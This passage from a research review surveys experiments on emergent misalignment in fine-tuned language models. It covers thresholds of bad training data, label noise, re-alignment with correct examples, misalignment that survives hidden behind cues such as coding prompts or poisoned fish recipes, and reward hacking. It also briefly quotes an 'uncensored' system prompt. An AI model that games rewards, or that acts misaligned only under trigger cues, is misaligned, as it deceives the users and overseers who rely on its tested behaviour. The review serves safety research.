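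They tested for broad misalignment with general questions from earlier studies. When 90% of the training examples were incorrect, the finance models gave harmful answers 22.5% of the time after obvious errors and 38.9% after subtle ones. For the legal models, the rates were 29.7% and 46.5%, respectively. With 75% incorrect examples, the rates for obvious and subtle errors were 9.5% and 5.0% in finance and 2.3% and zero in law. At 50% or below, all of the rates were zero. The code models never gave a harmful answer to these questions, even when half of their code was bad. For health, the paper repeats the finance figures, so it can't be used to check the finding by Wang and colleagues that 25% bad health advice is enough to cause broad misalignment.

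### Subtle, obvious and accidental errors

An obviously wrong answer in Wang and colleagues' data might be advice never to see a doctor, while a subtly wrong one has more technical detail and looks plausible. When the training data contained no correct examples, the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. Some of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the grader excluded as incoherent.

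Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that subtle errors lose their effect faster than obvious ones as correct examples are mixed in. When 90% of the examples were incorrect, subtle errors produced more broad misalignment than obvious errors in both fields with data. At 75%, they produced less broad misalignment and far fewer bad answers within the field. The subtle errors may have varied more, so that no single wrong answer was more probable than the correct one. The grader may also have missed some of them, though it caught many at 90%. Nobody has tested either explanation.

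Researchers produced all of these errors by asking language models to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human mistakes, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code repositories and 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but only after they had become partly incoherent, and good human-written data had nearly the same effect as bad. Misalignment stayed below 1% in checkpoints that were still coherent. The toxic persona feature barely rose. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious. Still, thresholds measured with deliberately bad synthetic answers probably overstate how much broad harm an equal share of honest mistakes would cause.

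### Wrong labels in ordinary tasks

Researchers who study label noise look at these more ordinary mistakes. They corrupt some of the answers in a good dataset and measure how much worse the model becomes at the task it was trained on.

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on datasets that mixed correct and incorrect examples. To make the incorrect examples, they flipped positive and negative labels for sentiment classification and substituted an unrelated answer for question answering and English–French translation. They scored the models by accuracy, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation).

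| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
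| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 40% wrong answers in the training data, Qwen2's score fell 37 points in sentiment classification and two points in translation. Scores did not always fall as the share of wrong answers rose. Llama-2 did better on sentiment classification with 30% flipped labels than with none, and much worse at answering questions with 30% wrong answers than with 40%. Differences between neighbouring noise levels are therefore poor evidence of a threshold.

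With only two labels and greedy decoding, the mixture calculation predicts no loss of accuracy when 40% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label is still in the majority. But Qwen2's final accuracy was barely above chance. A model that learns from limited data evidently does not just learn the overall proportions of the labels, and Qwen2 may have memorised individual wrong labels or picked up accidental patterns in them.

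Typing errors and bad grammar in the inputs did much less harm. Nearly all scores stayed within three points of the clean result, and several improved slightly. This may be partly because the loss covers only the answer, so an example with a misspelt question still teaches the correct response. Li and Sen suggest that such noise can make a model more robust, although the gains are small enough to be due to chance. They also found that wrong labels altered the model's internal representations even on test items where its prediction had not changed, so accuracy understates how much those labels affected the model.

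Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, examined whether it matters how the errors are arranged. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and assigns a probability to each of several options, such as the departments that could handle a complaint, but does not write text. They trained it on 2,818 examples labelled by a language model and tested it on 1,065 others.

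| Wrong labels | Kind of error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.9% |
| 10% | Random | 86.7% |
| 20% | Random | 83.5% |
| 40% | Random | 78.1% |
| 20% | Confusable pair | 79.4% |

For the last row, they replaced each correct option with the wrong one that cleanly trained models were most likely to choose, so a given option was always replaced with the same wrong one. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the same number of random errors. They estimated that the dataset with random errors was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples, and the one with confusable errors as useful as about 455. Krestnikov's small transformers showed a similar pattern.

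Khan and Misri did not test a consistent but implausible error, so they can't tell whether consistency or plausibility caused the damage. They also chose the confusable pairs using the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and the one for 10% random errors is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points.

The model's confidence changed at a lower error rate than its accuracy did. When trained on clean labels, the model was overconfident by 6.6 points on average. With 10% random errors it was underconfident by 4.6 points, although its accuracy had hardly changed, and with 40% it was underconfident by 24.3 points. The mixture calculation predicts roughly this, but the mislabelled examples in the training's calibration step probably also contributed.

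### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning that developers use for mathematics, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares their final answers with the label, and training makes the matching attempts more probable. A wrong label therefore harms the model only if some of its attempts reach that wrong answer. If none do, all attempts fail equally and the model learns nothing from the problem. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy supplied answers, and the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability change its weights the most.

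Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the harmful labels active and the others inactive. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to produce, and the active labels were the model's own wrong answers. The model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests before training, and the table shows its average afterwards.

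| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Even with 70% active errors, the model finished about ten points above its starting level, and it fell below that level only at 90%. The comparison includes no run with entirely correct labels, so the effect of the first 10% of errors is unknown.

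Yang and colleagues also tracked the model's most frequent answer to each training problem when half the labels were wrong. Early in training, this answer became correct more often, at a similar rate for correctly and wrongly labelled problems. The wrongly labelled ones fell behind only later. They improved at first because the model uses the same weights for all problems, so learning to solve the correctly labelled ones also helps with the rest.

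Their theorem for this early phase compares the probability of the correct answer with that of the wrong label on a mislabelled problem. On average, the logarithm of the ratio changes in proportion to

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where ρ is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how far an update on a correct problem carries over to a mislabelled one. The correct answer gains ground as long as

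ρ < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

If both kinds of update are equally strong, the limit is 50% when γ is 1, 33% when γ is 0.5 and 9% when γ is 0.1. The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label.

The researchers used this effect to repair the data during training. When the model's most frequent answer had stayed the same and was becoming more frequent, they replaced the original label with it. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones.

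### Adding benign examples on other subjects

In all of these experiments, the correct examples answered the same kinds of prompt as the incorrect ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, instead interleaved benign examples from a general instruction dataset with 5,400 examples of insecure code or of harmful legal, medical or security advice. They kept all the bad examples, which avoids the ambiguity of mixtures with a fixed total, where adding correct examples also means removing incorrect ones.

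The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that were misaligned, first for general questions and then for questions from the field of the bad data. It gives the amount of added benign data as a percentage of the original dataset.

| Bad data | General, none added | General, 1% added | General, 5% added | General, 50% added | Own field, none added | Own field, 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
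| Code | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 |

Just 54 benign examples, or 1%, removed between a third and two thirds of the broad misalignment, but even 2,700 made practically no difference to the narrow behaviour. The model can probably learn both behaviours by using the subject of the prompt as a cue. Kaczér and colleagues count the survival of the narrow behaviour as a success because they want a defence that lets customers of a fine-tuning service teach a model any narrow task. The same result is a failure for a developer trying to get rid of insecure code. The general questions also don't test how the model would respond to prompts that resemble the bad data.

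The main drawback was incoherence. With 20% randomly chosen benign data, incoherent answers to general questions rose from 22.7% to 33.4% in the legal model and from 11.2% to 28.3% in the medical one. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so the increase could make the defence look better than it is. However, it does not explain the main result, because with 5% benign data, the legal model's misalignment fell by 23 points while its incoherence also fell slightly.

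Kaczér and colleagues reduced this incoherence by choosing the benign examples more carefully. They preferred answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned model less coherent. With 5% of such data, misalignment fell by 94% on average, and all four models were more coherent than without any defence. Using benign answers written by the original model also limited the incoherence. Careful selection had a less clear advantage in a 32-billion-parameter model. At 5%, the legal model gave 4.0% misaligned answers with selected data and 3.2% with random data, although selection did better for medical advice. Each result comes from a single run.

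The method takes little computing time. Training time grows in proportion to the added data, and Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. They also tried penalising the model for departing from its original predictions. This too reduced broad misalignment and roughly halved the insecure answers to coding questions, but it prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators.

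### Why no single tolerable percentage emerges

Whether a dataset contains too many errors can depend on what is measured, even for a single model. The legal model that Ouyang and colleagues trained with 75% subtle errors gave no harmful answers to general questions, so a developer worried about broad misalignment might accept that dataset. But the model also gave bad answers to 10% of legal questions, so a law firm would reject it.

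The subject of the training data also affects the result, though experiments rarely isolate it. When obvious errors made up 90% of the data, the finance and legal models of Ouyang and colleagues became broadly misaligned, but the code model did not. Subject may not be the only reason, because a faulty program is a very different kind of error from reckless financial advice. Within a single subject, errors that agree with one another can do twice as much damage as random ones.

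Yang and colleagues' formula helps to explain why the prompts of the correct examples matter so much. They derived it for reinforcement learning, but the reasoning should also apply to supervised fine-tuning, where correct examples can only protect behaviour that their updates affect. Training on ordinary answers about many subjects strongly affects how a model responds to general questions, so a few dozen of these answers had a visible effect on broad misalignment. It has very little effect on responses to coding requests, and models kept writing insecure code even with thousands of ordinary answers in the training data. Training on secure answers to coding requests affects that behaviour directly.

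The effect of a given percentage of errors can also depend on the size of the dataset. When Khan and Misri made 20% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with the full dataset and by 5.6 points with half of it, even though the smaller dataset contained half as many errors. For some planted behaviours, by contrast, the number of bad examples matters more than their share.

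## Experiments that add correct examples after incorrect ones

A developer may notice only after training that a model has learned a bad behaviour, when it is too late to change the mix of training examples. The obvious remedy is to train the model further on correct examples. Most experiments that test this measure broad misalignment, which tends to disappear after surprisingly little training. There is less evidence on whether the narrow behaviour that caused it also disappears.

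### Re-aligning GPT-4o

The main retention curve comes from Wang and colleagues. They started with a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, in batches of four, and tested both during training. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to their 44 test prompts.

| Steps | Correct examples | After secure code | After health advice |
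|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Forty examples of secure code removed about three quarters of the misalignment, and 40 of health advice removed about two thirds. Although health advice is unrelated to programming, only 0.5% of answers were still misaligned after 35 steps of training on it, compared with 0.1% for secure code. That difference may be due to chance. According to a footnote, the 0.1% is a single ambiguous answer, which implies that the researchers graded roughly a thousand answers each time. If so, the health model gave about five misaligned answers and the code model one.

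Accounts differ on the number of correct examples. The paper's main text gives 120 examples for 35 steps, although 35 batches of four contain 140. An overview table gives 200, and the abstract mentions a few hundred. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter summary of the work, gives 30 steps, or 120 examples, with a final rate of 0%. The figure of 120 probably corresponds to step 30, when the score had already reached 0.1%.

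By any of these counts except the vague one in the abstract, the correction used only 2% to 3% as many examples as the original training. This makes re-alignment look easier than it was, because the correction used much smaller batches. The correction took more than a third as many steps as the original training, which may be the fairer comparison.

The end of the curve is also steeper than the two-answer calculation predicts. The calculation, fitted to the secure-code scores at steps 0 and 10, gives 2.3% at step 20 and 1.6% at step 30, but the measured scores were 0.8% and 0.1%. It assumes that the correct examples train the same behaviour that the test measures, whereas here the model trained on coding requests and the test consisted mostly of general questions. Insecure code may still have been fairly probable when misaligned answers to general questions had almost vanished, so each secure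 example would have continued to change the weights substantially. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What remained after re-alignment

Wang and colleagues also used a larger set of 179 prompts, which covers more kinds of bad behaviour, including hallucination and insecure coding. Their baseline was a model trained only on secure code. All scores fell during re-alignment, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and some were still above the baseline after 180 steps (720 examples).

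After re-alignment, the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject reverses more of the earlier fine-tuning, while training on another subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. This fits the mixing experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, in which benign examples on other subjects removed most of the broad misalignment but left the narrow behaviour intact. A model that no longer gives misaligned answers to general questions may therefore still write insecure code.

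The toxic persona feature became less active as the misalignment score fell. After the health advice, its average activation remained slightly above baseline, so the correction had not fully reversed the internal change even though only 0.5% of the answers were misaligned. This small difference may have no practical effect, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o trained on insecure code still gave some misaligned answers under a coding-related system prompt (standing instructions to the model) even after 10,000 benign examples.

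Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misaligned behaviour. They also advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training, presumably because no later training follows to correct its effects.

### Corrections unrelated to the error

Health advice resembles what the coding data should have been, in that it is at least correct. Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, tried a correction even less related to the error. In a one-week project, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions and absurd answers to factual ones, such as that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. To correct this, they trained the model for four epochs on questions and answers made from six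 optimistic essays about AI.

Both the misalignment and the factual errors returned to about their original levels. Essays about the future of AI are unlikely to mention who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so the model must have kept most of this knowledge throughout, and the medical training had evidently only suppressed it. Tennant and colleagues ran the same sequence with insecure code, but the code had barely misaligned the model, so there was little to correct.

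Tennant and colleagues chose optimistic essays to test the idea that positive writing about AI makes a model behave better. The experiment can't support that idea, because they didn't compare the essays with other text. As a reader pointed out in a comment, the model may have forgotten the bad medical advice, as it might have after training on anything else. This is plausible because GPT-4o recovered after training on health advice. Tennant and colleagues also tested the model under an unusual system prompt, which told it that it was uncensored and had to fulfil the user's will, so the rates may not apply to ordinary use.

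Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied the choice of correction data much more systematically. Their prompts covered three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They trained a separate copy of a model on the misaligned answers from each combination, then corrected each copy with each of the 12 aligned datasets. This gave 144 pairings of misaligned and aligned datasets for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

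In most pairings, the share of misaligned answers to 240 general prompts fell close to zero, whether or not the correct examples shared a subject or task with the bad ones. The misalignment, by contrast, had spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved more when tutoring in other subjects than when giving critiques.

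These results confirm that the correction does not need to match the error, but they don't show how quickly it works. Each correction lasted about 256 steps, seven times as long as GPT-4o's, and Askin and colleagues tested the models only at the end. Matching data might therefore have worked faster without changing the final scores. Models also don't always recover. In the experiments on behavioural self-awareness described earlier, the smallest model scored as more harmful after correct code than after incorrect code.

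### Why recovery may be so easy

Askin and colleagues also corrected models by training them, as students, to match the answers or probabilities of an aligned teacher model. All three versions of this method brought misalignment close to its original level, including on the subjects and tasks of the bad data. When they reversed the roles, a misaligned teacher made an aligned student worse, but the student did not become as misaligned as the teacher. They suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. Filtering may also explain part of it, because in two of the three versions they removed harmful answers from the misaligned teacher's output before training the student but kept everything that the aligned teacher wrote.

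Research on a different kind of loss supports the idea that earlier safety training helps a model recover. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples completely reversed this effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. A fixed prefix achieved some of the recovery without training, cutting the rate of harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The prefix contains no new knowledge about safety, so the model must have retained much of its safe behaviour.

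Emergent misalignment may fade quickly for the same reason, because the correct examples only have to bring out behaviour the model never lost. If so, errors would last longer when the model has no established correct behaviour to return to. Researchers could test this by repeating the re-alignment experiment on a model without safety training, such as the "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues misaligned in a separate experiment.

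### Repeated cycles and the length of the answers

A rapid recovery does not always last, but it did in Rao and colleagues' first cycles of risky and safe financial advice. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct recovered within about 40 safe examples and then resisted a second round of risky advice. Results were similar at both LoRA ranks. When the safe advice came first (the good–bad–good order), the misalignment rate fluctuated more but still reached relatively high levels.

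However, the safe answers in these runs were much longer than the risky ones, which could have caused the drop. Forty long answers contain more tokens than 40 short ones, so they give the model more to learn from. Long answers may also have moved the model back towards the careful, detailed style of its original training, and its aligned behaviour may have returned with that style. Neither possibility easily explains why the model then withstood a whole stage of training on short, risky answers, and Rao and colleagues do not propose a mechanism.

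After they matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the recovered model again, and they report similar trends for bad medical advice.

The paper's abstract is misleading about this result. It states that the "apparent rapid realignment" largely disappeared once the lengths matched. But the caption of the matched-data graph reports a trend of re-alignment, and the discussion describes models that could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment. The resistance to a second round of bad data disappeared instead. Rao and colleagues do not state how many safe examples the model needed when the lengths matched, so it is unclear whether re-alignment also became slower.

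They also looked for signs of misalignment in the LoRA matrices. Earlier research had found that the weights suddenly change direction around when misalignment appears. To detect such turns, they compared the change in the matrices over the five steps before each point with the change over the five steps after it. They found a turn near step 200 of the first risky stage, but it did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate. In later stages, the weights turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. At least in this form, tracking changes in the weights cannot replace testing the model's answers.

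The evidence comes from only one base model and mostly from one dataset. The test set has only eight questions, so a model that always answered seven of them perfectly and one harmfully would have a misalignment rate of 12.5%. Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of compliance with harmful requests but found no strong effect. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions.

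### Whether length could explain the GPT-4o result

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment in GPT-4o falls quickly after a few correct examples. They did not retrain the re-aligned model on insecure code or claim that re-alignment would protect it, so their experiment has no counterpart to the part of Rao and colleagues' result that disappeared. Re-alignment still occurred in Qwen when the lengths were matched, although its speed is uncertain.

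Length could still have affected the speed in GPT-4o. Secure code often needs extra lines, for instance to check a user's input, so the secure answers may have been longer than the insecure ones. Wang and colleagues don't mention matching the lengths when they describe their data. The health advice differed even more from the insecure code, since it was prose. Training on prose could also have affected the model's score by weakening its tendency to answer general questions with code.

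Such differences probably do not explain the whole effect. Secure code and health advice are very different kinds of text, yet they produced almost the same curve, so a superficial cause would have to work equally well for both. Huang and colleagues observed similarly quick recoveries in three other models, which is further evidence against this explanation. To test it directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of the same misaligned model on secure code of different lengths, some shorter than the insecure code and some longer.

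### Controls for a retention curve

A curve that levels off above zero can also be misleading, because almost any fine-tuning may produce a few answers that count as misaligned. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, a model trained on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers to the standard eight questions 5.9% of the time, and a model trained on scatological preferences did so 4.5% of the time. Other researchers had reported a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. If misalignment stops falling at about 5%, the remaining misaligned answers may therefore be unrelated to the original errors.

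In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) designed the EMERGE benchmark to deal with such problems and applied it to eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They did not study re-alignment, but most of their controls would also improve a retention curve.

EMERGE compares every fine-tuned model with the model from which it started. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

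Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is the increase divided by the largest possible increase. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2, and so does a rise from 60% to 68%. In a two-stage experiment, researchers could calculate this score at every checkpoint relative to the model before the first stage. If the score returned to zero, the model would be back at its original rate, even if that rate was above zero.

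For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls scored close to zero for misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general could explain the misalignment in the other models. A control for a retention curve would have to go through both stages of fine-tuning.

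To isolate broad misalignment, the researchers removed test questions on the subject of the training data. For example, they did not ask a model trained on insecure code for malware. If a re-alignment experiment uses correct examples from a different field, the test of broad behaviour should exclude both subjects. After that model is retrained on correct health advice, better answers to health questions might show only that it had learned the new material. A separate test is needed for the narrow behaviour, which in this case is writing insecure code.

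A misalignment rate can also fall because a model has become incoherent or refuses to answer. Domingues and colleagues therefore tracked coherence, refusals and general ability separately. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, so its misalignment scores covered far fewer answers. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest rise in misalignment, lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, which may explain some of its wrong answers.

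The benchmark contains 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two language models from different families grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues also asked the usual eight questions, and found that the results predicted the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but predicted the kind of change poorly. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. A retention curve based only on these questions could therefore reach zero while other harmful behaviour remained, much as some of GPT-4o's scores on the larger set of prompts stayed above the baseline.

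Besides answers matched in length, re-alignment experiments need a control run with the same amount of training on unrelated text. EMERGE does not provide this control, which would separate the effect of correct answers from the effect of further training of any kind. Tennant and colleagues' experiment also lacked it.

Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their confidence intervals do not include the variation between training runs. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, with an average score of 0.001. They suggest that LoRA may have had little effect on it because the added matrices reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, while the other 48 use a different mechanism that LoRA did not change. If a model like this kept a bad habit after a correction with the same method, the habit might seem durable when the correction had been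 too weak.

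## Tests that use prompts resembling the incorrect training data

Most re-alignment experiments measure recovery with general questions, which look nothing like the data that misaligned the model. For example, the data used to fine-tune a model on insecure code contains thousands of programming requests but no questions about boredom or dinner parties. To look for a remaining effect, researchers can ask a model the same questions twice, first in their ordinary form and then with a feature of the bad training data added as a cue, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. If misaligned answers appear only with the cue, the misalignment is still present but has become conditional.

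An odd prompt format might make any model answer strangely, so researchers also give the same prompts to a control, either the original model or a copy trained on correct answers. The questions have nothing to do with programming, so the test still measures broad misalignment rather than the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

Prompts that resemble the training data can increase misalignment even if that data contains no benign examples. In the original experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context. Jan Dubiński, Betley and colleagues cite these figures in *Conditional misalignment* and suggest that fine-tuning on bad data has two effects, a general change in behaviour and a change tied to features of the training prompts. Correct examples might remove the general change but leave much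 of the change tied to the prompts.

### Poisoned fish recipes

In their first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues built datasets of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. All the other recipes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes, then asked the models the usual eight questions in both an ordinary version and a version with a maritime theme.

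With 20% poisoned recipes in its fine-tuning data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall.

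The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, so these rates correspond to about nine, four and one misaligned answers, and the last could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single rate, since maritime questions produced more misalignment than ordinary ones in both models and the rate rose with the share of poisoned recipes.

The paper's main text gives a misalignment rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but the appendix describes misalignment spreading to ordinary questions as the share of poisoned recipes grew. GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions when 10% of the recipes were poisoned, so the safe recipes hid only part of its misalignment.

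Since the datasets contained no safe fish recipes, a model could fit them perfectly by giving unsafe recipes for fish and behaving well otherwise, as the theory of mixtures with a cue predicts. It would not need to give bad advice about boredom or money. The cue seems to have limited when the model misbehaved more than the kind of misbehaviour.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used benign data with a completely different form. They took requests for help from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4.1 answer them, and mixed the results with insecure code in various proportions. They trained at least three copies of each model on each mixture. As a cue, they used a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

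On ordinary questions, average misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. The table shows the rates with the coding prompt.

| Insecure share | GPT-4o with the cue | GPT-4.1 with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o's rate rose by less than three percentage points between the 20% and 90% shares of insecure code, even though the ratio of insecure to benign examples rose 36-fold, from 1:4 to 9:1. Some misalignment appeared under the cue even with 5% insecure code.

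Some of the broad misalignment that benign examples seemed to remove in the mixing experiments by Kaczér and colleagues may therefore still appear when prompts resemble the incorrect training data.

Misalignment also rose without the exact wording of the one system prompt. It rose when the researchers embedded the questions in code for a web application, asked for the answer as the value of a Python variable, or only stated that the user was a professional Python programmer. The statement about the user had a smaller effect than the code templates.

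On some individual questions, more insecure code led to fewer misaligned answers. When GPT-4o was offered one wish and asked to be specific, with the cue present, it was misaligned most often after training on an intermediate share of insecure code and less often at higher shares. On other questions, misalignment emerged abruptly beyond a certain share. To check for noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies of GPT-4o instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. This check is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the highest and lowest points of a noisy curve tend to be far apart. Still, a single question is clearly a poor basis for estimating how much bad data a model can tolerate.

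The general pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from a different developer, which the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA on the same mixtures of code and chat. They then replaced the insecure code with bad security advice and used the request "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" as the cue. The model again seemed aligned on ordinary questions, and its misalignment under the cue grew with the share of bad advice. Many real users make that request, so a cue doesn't have to be unusual formatting.

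None of these mixtures included secure answers to coding requests, which would have made a coding format less useful as a cue. The results therefore apply to dilution with unrelated benign data, and they don't show that the conditional effect would be as large if secure code were mixed in.

### Benign training after insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues also used the same data in sequence, training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the benign chat examples. With batches of four, training on 10,000 benign examples took 2,500 steps, about 70 times as many as Wang and colleagues needed to bring GPT-4o's misalignment close to zero on their general test.

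After training on 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

Three copies of the model each answered eight questions 100 times, for 2,400 answers per condition. The rate of 0.41% is therefore about ten misaligned answers, and the ordinary rate is about one. The difference is probably real, but the factor of ten is very uncertain. In the GPT-4o copy that the researchers examined in detail, the misaligned answers under the cue came from two of the eight questions.

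GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, and so did a run that used Alpaca prompts as the benign data. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment when the cue was present, even after about 43,000 benign examples.

After training on a mixture with four benign examples for every insecure one, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers under the cue 22.3% of the time. When it trained on 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 benign ones, the rate was 0.41%, even though there were fewer than two benign examples for every insecure one. The proportion of benign data cannot explain this difference, so the order probably matters.

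There are at least two plausible reasons. In a shuffled dataset, insecure examples keep appearing until the end of training, so they can restore any link between code and misbehaviour that the benign examples have weakened. Training on a mixture also rewards the model for telling the two contexts apart from the start. Training only on insecure code does not, and the model already gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions before the correction begins. Later benign training may then weaken the behaviour in all contexts, but less completely in those that resemble code. Dubiński and colleagues did not design the two experiments to isolate the effect of order, and differences in the length of training may also have contributed.

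The comparison suggests that a final stage of clean training works better than dilution. However, the sequential experiment started with a model trained only on insecure code, and a developer is more likely to start with one trained on a mixture. That model may have learned to rely on a cue, in which case a final clean stage without the cue might work less well.

### Safety training after reward hacking

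In a more realistic study from Anthropic in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without doing it properly. The models learned this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training, and they became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

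Dubiński and colleagues report that this safety training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions rather than only talking to a user, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. That was the highest figure among several tests, so the typical amount may have been smaller.

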